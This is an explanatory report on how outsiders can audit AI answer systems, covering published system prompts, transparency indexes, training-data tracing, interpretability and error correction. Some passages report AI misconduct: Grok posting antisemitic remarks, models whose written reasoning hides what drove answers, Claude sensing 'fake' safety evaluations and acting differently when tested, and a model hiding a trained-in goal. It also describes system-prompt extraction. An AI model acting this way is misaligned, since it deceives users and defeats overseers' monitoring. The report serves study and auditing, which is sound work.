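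In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the system prompts for two Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer prompt forbids reproducing song lyrics, poems and passages from books, with an exception for lyrics and poems published before 1929. Anthropic added the section within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing it over song lyrics. Willison doubts that this was a coincidence, and he is probably right, but the prompt doesn't include the reason for the new rule.

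Another new instruction, more directly relevant to factual answers, is for Claude to keep "disclaimers and caveats" brief and spend most of the response on the main answer. A reader of the prompt would know that a short answer may omit a qualification, such as the one about the Eiffel Tower's two dates.

A prompt can also supply facts. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. According to the prompt, this notice is Claude's only source of information about these events. If a user asks about them with search off, the answer comes from the prompt, not from a retrieved page or training. If the prompt were unpublished, a critic would probably attribute the answer to training.

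According to the current version of *System prompts*, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search on use other versions, which it doesn't publish there. The missing versions matter most for Claude as an answer system. An earlier copy of the page lacked this explanation, so readers could easily have assumed they were seeing the prompt for every chat.

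Willison found a sign that the published prompt is incomplete when he asked Fable 5.1 about its ability to end an abusive conversation. The model's answer described rules that weren't in the published prompt and listed their source as extra blocks for particular features, including web search and citation guidelines. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statements and with an earlier leak. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) discusses instructions for Claude's tools that had become public although Anthropic had left them out of its release.

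### What xAI's prompts could not explain

xAI started publishing Grok's prompts after an embarrassing failure. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. According to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub so that the public could review "every prompt change". It did not reveal exactly what the unauthorised change had said.

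A similar change had occurred in February 2025. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok briefly censored sources that discussed Musk and President Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had altered the prompt without approval. A reader who checked Grok's citations at the time could have found them all accurate without knowing that an instruction had removed others.

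According to PolitiFact, xAI added instructions to Grok's public prompt over the 4 July weekend to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison's best guess was that those instructions had caused the posts.

xAI gave a different explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update on the night of 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions, and it was live for 16 hours. xAI said that it had run experiments to find the lines responsible, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. One line told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering.

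Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the first of those lines had never appeared in the published history. So if xAI's account is right, a careful critic who relied on the public prompt identified the wrong cause. Outsiders can't confirm that account, because xAI ran the experiments itself on a prompt nobody else had seen.

Even a complete prompt would have explained only part of what happened. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts and that developers first train them on unfiltered text from the internet. Willison cites Ian Bicking's argument that a small change to the prompt couldn't push other companies' models that far. Bicking offers no systematic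 comparison, but his objection is a good one, because the same sentence can affect two models differently. In July 2025 xAI disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

A few days later, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. One of its searches was for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, and had then searched for what Musk or xAI might have said. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company changed the prompt in response. By xAI's account, no instruction had told Grok to do this, so users could discover it from the searches they saw but not by reading the prompt.

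xAI's prompt repository shows no update after 18 November 2025, though the company updated several other repositories in August and September 2026. Either Grok's prompts stayed the same for ten months or xAI stopped publishing the changes. The repository alone can't settle the question, but the second explanation seems much more likely.

### Testing whether a published prompt is in use

Outsiders can sometimes confirm that a particular line of a prompt reaches the model. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent Claude the same request, Claude offered the same axolotl in nearly the same words. Training on the example could also have produced this result, but the simplest explanation is that the prompt was in use.

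A critic can also ask the model to recite its instructions. Willison did this with ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025. He got the same text from several approaches and concluded that it was probably the real prompt. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) used a similar method to get the names of 23 tools available to Claude, including tools for searching the web and fetching pages.

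A model's recitation of its system prompt is less reliable when the model can search the web. In July 2025, a user got what looked like a system prompt from Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version of Grok. Willison noted that the model might have searched the web and found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4. He couldn't tell whether it had, because Grok 4 Heavy didn't show how it produced its answers.

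API users face this uncertainty too. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API. He hadn't supplied the date, but the model answered correctly. He then added a system prompt telling it to speak French, and it gave the right date in French. OpenAI was evidently sending the model text that the API's users had not written. Another user extracted what seemed to be that text, including an instruction to keep answers fairly short. Willison couldn't confirm it but thought it was probably accurate. An auditor who tests a model through an API may therefore be testing it with instructions they don't know about.

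All these methods are better at showing that a prompt contains a particular line than at showing that the published version is complete. Successful tests of published lines would not rule out an unpublished one. Willison suggested that xAI's repository should update automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt. This would prevent employees from forgetting to publish a change, but it might not have revealed the July instructions, which came from a separate piece of code.

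### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator they satisfy. The 2025 edition has 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use. Several cover disclosures discussed here, including the system prompt, the change log, and the sources and cost of licensed data.

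| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Indicators | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Original | The index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Original | The companies, in reports to the team |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Revised | 7 companies, and the team for the other 6 |

The scores of 58 and 40 measure somewhat different things, so the fall doesn't necessarily show a collapse in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added new indicators and "raised the bar" for several old ones, so a company that disclosed the same facts in both years could have lost points.

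The 2025 edition also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 mean would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports dropped from 74% to 30%, and companies that prepared their own reports tended to score higher.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and stricter criteria probably don't explain all of that, since Amazon's fell by only 2. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet. Stanford CRFM lists o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3 among the models in the last edition (*A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025), and newer models have since replaced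 them.

Another reason the index is a poor guide to answer systems is that none of its 100 indicators covers the search index, the ranking method or the retrieval trace. A company could score 100 without revealing anything about how its product chooses sources. IBM scored 95, while Google and OpenAI, whose answer systems reach far more people, were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

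Outsiders can sometimes examine a model even if its developer scores low. DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored below the average, yet they let anyone download their models' weights.

### An answer system with open parts

Outsiders can check much more of an AI answer system when its parts are public, as they are for OpenScholar, which answers questions about scientific research. Akari Asai and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released it in November 2024, along with its code, model weights and a searchable collection of 45 million open-access papers. The system retrieves passages from the collection, and a second model reorders them by relevance. A language model then drafts an answer with citations, comments on its own draft, searches again if something is missing and revises the text.

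The team built one version with a small open model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 and another with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which outsiders can use only through OpenAI's interface. Suppose both versions say that a drug halves the risk of stroke, but the best trial found no effect.

| Possible cause | Check with the open model | Check with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The trial isn't in the collection | Search the collection | The same |
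| The search ranked the trial too low | Read the relevance scores and repeat the search | The same |
| The model misread the passage | Run it again with identical text and settings | Run it again, but OpenAI may have changed or withdrawn the model |
| The model relied on memory | Remove passages and measure the change in the answer's probability | Remove passages and count how often the answer changes |

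The first two checks don't depend on the language model, so opening the code and documents is worthwhile even if the model stays closed. Those checks would also show whether the search missed a page such as DW's or the model ignored it.

A critic can check more of the open model because they can keep a copy. If someone reports a mistake, another person can reproduce it years later with the same weights, documents and settings. If someone can't reproduce a mistake in a closed model, the report might have been false, the company might have fixed the problem, or the answer might vary by chance. The open version is still partly closed because Meta didn't release Llama's training data. Even when training data are public, it is difficult to trace an answer back to them.

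An open repository doesn't prove that a public website runs the same code, just as xAI's published prompt didn't prove which prompt Grok was using. Users can avoid this problem by running an open system themselves, but that doesn't show them what happens on the developer's servers. Users of xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, discovered that it was uploading their files to xAI, and in July 2026 the company disabled the feature and published the source code. According to The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*, the disabled upload function is still in the code. Programmers can check what the agent does on their own computers, but not whether xAI has kept Musk's promise to delete the files it had already received.

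### What the law requires

Current laws require more disclosure about training than about answers. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, give technical documentation to the authorities on request, and provide some information to firms that build products on their models.

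The official template for the summary calls for large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. Such a list could show that a developer relied heavily on a certain site, but not whether a particular page was in the training data. Even after the 2026 amendments, neither article requires a company to show users its system prompt, its ranking criteria or the pages it retrieved for an answer.

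Since January 2026, California's training-data law, AB 2013, has required developers to post a summary of the datasets they used, including the sources or owners and whether they bought or licensed any of the data. The summary only has to be high-level, so developers don't have to disclose the price or conditions of a licence. The law also doesn't provide for an auditor to compare the summary with the data.

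The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to covering the parts of a system that affect its answers. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for a yearly independent audit. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, such as threats to public health or elections.

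Google Search has this designation, so such a request should be able to cover AI Overviews. A separate chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it too. The researcher must be studying a systemic risk in the EU, so a user who wants to know why one answer omitted DW's page can't make this kind of request.

### The case for secrecy

Companies' best reason for keeping parts of an answer system secret is to make its rankings harder to manipulate. If OpenAI published the exact weight of every ranking factor, the networks that already place pages to influence AI answers could design pages to match. Without those weights, they can still experiment and see what ChatGPT cites, but the work is slower and less certain.

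A company could disclose some facts about source selection without helping spammers much, such as which sites it excludes, whether a licensing deal affects ranking, and how often it changes the method. Google already explains how Google-Extended works, and Grossman and colleagues used that explanation to work out why Gemini never cited the BBC.

The security argument for secrecy is weaker for system prompts. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reported that some people in the industry warned that criminals could exploit Anthropic's published prompts, but it concluded that publication didn't significantly increase the threat. Determined people extract prompts anyway, as they did with the tool instructions for Claude 4, so secrecy mostly keeps prompts from ordinary users, who won't try to extract them. A company may still have good reason to withhold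 a few lines, such as the details of a filter for dangerous requests.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern for training data and ranking methods, which cost a great deal to develop, than for prompts. Anthropic's practice suggests that a company can publish a large part of its prompts without ruining its business. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than those serving consumers. This could mean that business customers demand more information, in which case some of the secrecy in consumer products reflects weak demand rather than a need to protect trade secrets.

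Privacy is a strong reason not to publish retrieval traces in bulk, since the search queries may contain personal details, but it doesn't justify hiding a trace from the user who asked the question. Copyright is the remaining obstacle to showing users their own traces, since a publisher may let a system read an article without letting it display the full text.

### Confidential access for auditors

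An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could examine what a company won't publish. Under the Digital Services Act, a company can object to a vetted researcher's request if the data would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but the company must then propose another way to provide the data or other data that would serve the purpose. For example, it could let the researcher study records in a secure room without copying them.

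An audit of system prompts could be fairly simple. The auditor would pick past requests at random, look at the full text the model received, and compare the system prompt in each with the published version. The auditor could then report how many prompts differed without revealing what any user had asked.

The July 2025 incident shows roughly how many requests an audit would need to sample. The old instructions were live for 16 hours, or about 2.2% of a 30-day month. If traffic was steady, a random sample of 59 requests from that month would have had a 73% chance of including at least one affected request, and a sample of 299 would have had a 99.9% chance. Such an audit could therefore have found a prompt missing from the public repository, though only after users had seen the results.

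The auditor's sample has to come from the records of the running system. If the company chooses the requests or supplies a clean copy of the prompt, the auditor learns little more than a reader of the company's website. The auditor would also need permission to publish a bad result, because a company that can veto the report could publicize only the audits it passes.

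## What stays hidden inside the model?

Suppose an auditor has the full prompt, every retrieved passage, the code and the model's weights. The system retrieved pages from EBSCO and DW, passed both to the model, and answered that the Eiffel Tower opened to the public on 31 March 1889. The auditor can rule out a missing page, a bad ranking and a secret instruction, but still can't tell why the model used EBSCO's passage over DW's, which parts of the answer came from the model's memory, or how it will answer the next question about an opening date.

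### What open weights allow

Access to the weights lets the auditor run experiments on the model. Here are three that could help to explain the wrong date:

| Possible reason for "31 March" | Experiment |
|---|---|
| EBSCO's passage came first | Swap the two passages |
| EBSCO's wording was closer to the question | Reword DW's passage |
| The model had learned 31 March in training | Give the tower an invented name in the question and both passages |

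Suppose only the swap changes the answer to 15 May. The auditor knows that order mattered for this question, but not why or whether it will matter for others. The auditor can't test every variation, because a system that retrieves 20 passages could include or omit them in over a million combinations, even before anyone changes their order or wording. A good explanation would let the auditor predict the results of experiments that nobody has run.

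These experiments only require control over the text, so an auditor could also run them on a closed model through an API. With open weights, the auditor can read or change the model's intermediate numbers too. But those numbers are unlabelled, and the auditor can't tell from the weights file which of them made the model favour one passage.

### Matching an answer to the training data

Model memory is easier to investigate if the training data are public too, as they are for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches those data for the exact words of an answer. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it covers 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works like this:

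1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, which are usually long or contain rare words. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents by their relevance to the question and answer.

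The team sorted the text in advance, like a dictionary. A search that halves a sorted list at each step needs about 42 steps to find one place among 4.6 trillion. Tracing an answer took about 4.5 seconds on average.

When an OLMo model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," the tool highlighted the phrase and found documents that contained it. Users can try this on the institute's public website and can often open the web page a document came from.

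A match shows that a phrase in the answer also appeared in the training data, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the match as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. The model may have learned the fact from other pages that worded it differently, and might have written the same phrase without the matching page. If an answer system also retrieves a page with that phrase, the match can't show whether the model used the retrieved copy or what it learned in training.

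Matches can even make a false sentence look well founded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, gives an example in which the tool separately matches two parts of a sentence about the singer Celine Dion: "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and "Eurovision Song Contest with the song". Similarly, "The Eiffel Tower opened to the public" could match one page and "on 31 March 1889" another, even if neither page contained the combined claim.

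The lack of a match is also weak evidence, because a small change in wording can prevent a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than another method on snippets of 7 tokens but much worse on those longer than 15. Each new name split the match into short pieces that many files shared.

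Most developers of answer systems couldn't give outsiders a tool for comparing answers with training data without revealing some of that data. The Gemini app has had a similar-looking "double-check response" feature, but it compares the answer with Google Search results, not with Gemini's training data.

### Estimating what a document caused

To find out whether a document caused an answer, researchers would ideally retrain the model without that document and compare the results. Testing every document this way for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct would take 3.2 billion training runs.

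Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining:

effect ≈ (1/n) × g_A · H⁻¹ g_D

Here n is the number of training documents. g_D has one number for each weight, which describes how training on the document changes that weight. g_A describes how the weights would have to change to make the answer more likely. H describes how the training error curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ adjusts g_D for that curvature. If the adjusted g_D points in the same direction as g_A, the document probably made the answer more likely.

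H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 32 billion weights it would contain about 10²¹ numbers. Researchers have to approximate it, and they still have to compute g_D for every document they want to score. Liu, Blanton and colleagues consider influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens, so their tool matches words instead.

The estimates can also be wrong. The formula assumes a small change to a model whose training has fully settled, but the training of large models seldom has, and approximating H adds more error. Even a correct estimate can mislead when many documents contain the same fact. If 10,000 pages give 31 March as the tower's opening date, deleting any one would hardly change the answer, so each page would get a score near zero even though the model learned the date from all of them together.

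In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust the model to make the answer more likely and, separately, less likely, then measure how well it predicts each training text after each change. They count the texts whose predictions change most as the most influential. They report better results than earlier methods, but still call the general task "a fundamental open problem".

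These methods are hard to check because researchers rarely know which document caused an answer. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test that partly solves this problem. Researchers train an existing model further on a set of abstracts and identify the facts it gets right only after that training. They then check whether a method can find the abstracts that state those facts. But if three abstracts state a fact and the model learned it from only one, a method gets credit for finding any of the three.

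*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues for judging data attribution methods by whether they help developers decide what to train a model on. That is a sensible test for developers, but a method could pass it and still often misidentify what caused a particular answer.

### What researchers have found inside models

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal numbers while it answers. Some of their clearest results on factual questions concern how a model recognises names.

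In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the model's internal state into many components, only a few of which are active at once. One component was active for known names such as LeBron James, and another for unknown ones such as Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The same two components also separated known from unknown films, cities and songs.

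When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" component, Gemma 2 2B declined nearly every question about unknown names, and even declined one about a famous player. When they strengthened the "known" component, the model invented details about Wilson Brown. The added signal was about twice as strong as the model's whole internal state at that point, so the experiment is better evidence of what the components can do than of what they usually do. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

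Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer, citing insufficient information. When it recognises a name, such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" components suppress that default and it answers. It declined a question about an unknown person called Michael Batkin, but when the researchers activated those components, it answered that he played chess. The same mistake can happen naturally if the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

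This may explain some invented answers, but it wouldn't help with the Eiffel Tower, which is so famous that the model would probably recognise it whether or not it had learned the right opening date. Ferrando and colleagues left out names that were neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, where a warning might be most useful. But they found other components that seemed to represent uncertainty and helped predict wrong answers, as confidence probes do.

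*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the research behind Anthropic's account. The researchers replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million components that are easier to interpret, and drew graphs of how the components affected one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method and its use on a different, 18-layer model.

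In one example, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Components for Texas became active and helped produce the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with components for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin without the intermediate step.

The graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic says that understanding the graph for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human work, while an answer system may give its model thousands of words of retrieved text.

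The method also doesn't explain why a model relies on one passage more than another, which an auditor would most want to know. Models use a mechanism called attention to move information from one part of the text to another, such as from a retrieved passage to the answer. The graphs treat attention as fixed, so they might show how EBSCO's passage led to "31 March", but not why attention gave more weight to that passage than to DW's.

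### Words the model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a less resource-intensive way to read part of a model's internal state. The researchers measured how small changes in that state affected the chance of the model producing each token in its vocabulary, immediately or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. They can use these averages to list the words that a given state makes the model more likely to produce, including words it never writes. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and confirmed key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

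When Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its internal representations included "spider", although neither the prompt nor the answer contained that word. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a test of 50 two-step questions, similar swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5.

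These representations are a small part of what happens inside the model. Typically about 25 are active at once, and they account for no more than 10% of the variation in its internal state. To find out which tasks depend on them, the researchers suppressed the strongest ones and tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. The model could still pick an answer out of a supplied passage and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. It became much worse at summarising, two-step reasoning and answering trivia questions from memory.

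If the same is true of answer systems, a model may be able to copy a date from EBSCO's page without relying much on anything this method can detect. The method would reveal less about the simplest retrieved answers than about those that combine sources or draw on memory. The method may also help detect attacks. In one example, the word list showed that the model had identified suspicious search results as a prompt injection, which is text planted to give the model unwanted instructions.

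The lists can be hard to interpret because they contain separate words without the relations between them. A list with "March", "May" and "public" wouldn't show which date the model connected with the public opening. The researchers couldn't make sense of some lists. They also can't predict whether a new task will depend on these representations.

Users can't apply the method to their own chats with Claude because it needs the model's internal numbers, but anyone can explore the word lists for some open models on a website called Neuronpedia. A developer could turn a signal for unfamiliar names into a warning next to an answer, but would first have to show that the warning worked in its own product.

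### Does the model's written reasoning explain its answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show it to users. The model generates this reasoning as text, just as it generates the answer, and the reasoning may omit what determined the answer.

For example, Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. It may have learned this explanation from people's writing while developing its own way to do the sum.

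Researchers often test written reasoning by giving the model a hint:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints that influenced their answers. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), they often did not, with faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some types of hint. The paper also reports a keyword analysis in which 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Users who skip the reasoning could therefore miss an influence that the model mentioned there.

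*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's stated reasoning can be faithful even if it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. Similarly, someone who says she chose a restaurant for its fish may be giving a true reason, even if she forgets to mention that a friend recommended it. The paper also warns that searching the reasoning for keywords can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that didn't affect its reasoning. The paper's experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

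Another kind of test changes the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If adding a mistake to one step doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't depend on that step.

The results are mixed. *Lie to Me* cites a study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the study used only one type of hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites another study, in which models settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning as if they were still deciding.

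How much a model's written reasoning contributes to its answer may depend on how difficult the question is. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest word representations in Sonnet 4.5, the model did much better on maths problems if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer directly. This suggests that the written steps helped it reach the answer. A question about an opening date needs few intermediate steps, so a paragraph about why EBSCO is the better source may have contributed little to the model's choice of source.

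Researchers also ask whether someone can detect a problem by monitoring a model's reasoning. *Lie to Me* calls this monitorability and says it varies sharply between model families. Newer models aren't necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Users can still use written reasoning to find things to check. If they read that two pages disagree about a date, they can open both pages. They also need to check whether a claim such as "EBSCO is more reliable" is true.

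### Can testing replace an understanding of the model?

The case for testing starts with the argument that people can rely on a system's record without knowing how it works, as doctors did with aspirin. Auditing the answers also catches failures in the search and the citations that studying the model alone would miss. No interpretability method described here can provide an error rate for questions about drug doses.

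Interpretability also depends on behavioural tests. Lindsey and colleagues say the most important check on their graphs is how their changes affect the model's actual output. They also say their published examples are successes and a biased sample. A convincing explanation of those examples may therefore be a poor guide to the model's other answers.

One reason to study a model's internals is that they may help predict its answers to questions nobody has tested. Two models might both answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one because it memorised a sentence and the other because it first identified the state as Texas. Both would score the same on that question but might answer differently about a less familiar city.

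Tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose one question in a million triggers a dangerous answer. A test of 10,000 random questions would have about a 1% chance of including such a question, but a product that handled 100 million questions a day would give about 100 dangerous answers in that time.

A model may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in Claude's internal state during safety evaluations. Suppressing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the evaluation had missed. Anthropic had earlier studied a version of Claude that learned in training to pursue a hidden goal. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found signs of it in the model's internal components.

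Auditors can test a model with questions from real users, which give it less reason to suspect a test. This is a good way to find common factual mistakes, but not rare failures or problems in situations that have never come up. Current interpretability methods can't guarantee finding those either. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the representations they found would be enough, because harmful behaviour could become automatic and bypass those representations.

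For someone deciding whether to rely on an answer system for drug doses, a recent, relevant test is more useful than current research on the model's internals. But that research can help auditors choose what to test. For example, Anthropic's finding about partly familiar names suggests that an audit should include obscure medicines that a model might recognise but have little information about, as well as famous and invented ones.

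## How can users and critics get a wrong answer corrected?

Someone who finds a wrong answer through a spot check or audit needs to know where the error came from before they can get it corrected, because a publisher, a search company and a model's developer can each fix only their own part of the system.

### Four possible causes of one mistake

Suppose an answer system says that the Eiffel Tower opened to the public on 31 March 1889, and that DW's later date is right.

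| Possible cause | What points to it | Who can fix it | How long the fix lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong web page | The cited page gives 31 March | The page's publisher | Until the system finds another page with the same mistake |
| An outdated index | The live page now gives 15 May, but the answer follows the old text | The search company, which the publisher can ask to visit the page again | Until the page changes again |
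| A misread passage | The page gives both dates and the model chose the wrong one | The developer, by changing the prompt, the model or the way the system cuts pages into passages | Until one of those changes again |
| Model memory | The model gives 31 March with search turned off | The model's developer | Possibly only until the next model |

There may be more than one cause, in which case correcting the page alone might not change the answer.

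A mistake can also seem fixed when it isn't. If an error appears in 10% of runs, ten repeat queries won't show it 35% of the time, so ten good answers after a supposed fix are weak evidence of a change. Lowering that chance below 5% takes 29 queries, each in a new chat.

### What happens to a complaint

Most answer systems have a thumbs-down button or something similar. Companies generally say they may use this feedback to improve their products, which isn't a promise to investigate a particular report. Users seldom learn what happened as a result of their feedback.

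Arguing with the chatbot doesn't help much. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes tests that Canadian privacy regulators ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ChatGPT between November 2023 and May 2024. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly said that an academic had taken part in a research project, and it repeated the claim when the testers asked it to confirm. Even if it had corrected itself, the model would have stayed the same, so it could have made the same mistake in another user's chat.

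Formal complaints rarely leave a public record, but a lawsuit against Google produced one. Two related publishers in Munich objected to what AI Overviews said about them, and the judgment, LG München I (2026), sets out the sequence:

1. On 20 and 26 January 2026, somebody searched for the main publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Both Overviews began with "Yes" and described dishonest practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions.
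2. On 2 February, the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter and an email. Google replied that day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, and referred them to an online form, which they then used.
3. On 10 February, according to the publishers, the same search still produced a similar text.
4. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.
5. Later Overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that appeared in similar contexts.

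The last version is a good correction because it addresses the confusion that seems to have caused the mistake. But Google attributed the change to machine learning, so an outsider can't tell whether it came from the complaint, a routine update or chance.

News organisations have sometimes had clearer results. In December 2024 the BBC complained that Apple's notification summaries had falsely attributed to it a report that Luigi Mangione, a murder suspect, had shot himself. Apple responded the following month by suspending summaries for news apps instead of repairing them. The summaries weren't an answer system, and it probably helped that the BBC could publicise its own complaint.

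The Canadian investigation also led to confirmed changes, although the clearest one concerned a privacy setting. Some people who used ChatGPT on a phone without an account couldn't stop OpenAI from training on their chats, and OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed this on 4 November 2025. It is harder to show that an audit of answers caused an improvement. The BBC's later results were better than its first, but the companies had updated their models in the meantime.

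Developers of open-source systems can take reports on a public issue tracker, where anyone can read the complaint, the reply and the change to the code. A tracker suits faults that other people can reproduce, such as a search that always skips a certain page. A closed issue shows only that the developers consider the problem solved.

### Why blocking an answer leaves the error in the model

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators how it handles a request to correct personal information:

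1. It verifies that the information relates to the person who made the request.
2. It checks whether the model produces the disputed statement.
3. It assesses the case, including whether the person is a public figure.
4. If the statement is wrong, it may try to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples.
5. If that isn't possible, it puts the person's name or other details on a blocklist. Filters then stop ChatGPT from answering questions about them or displaying them.

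The filters work on the text that enters and leaves the model and don't change its weights. If OpenAI removed the filter, or a user got past it by describing the person without naming them, the model could produce the same false statement again. Deleting the conversation in which the statement appeared doesn't even block it from future answers.

OpenAI says it can't delete a piece of information from a trained model. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights, and each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, so one document's effect spreads through the weights. OpenAI keeps no record of which data changed which weights. The regulators largely accepted this and agreed that blocking might sometimes be the only alternative to correction.

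The regulators were less satisfied with how OpenAI handles complaints from people with common names. If OpenAI can't verify that a statement is about the person complaining, it neither corrects nor blocks the statement. OpenAI gave the regulators no evidence of how often it can verify this.

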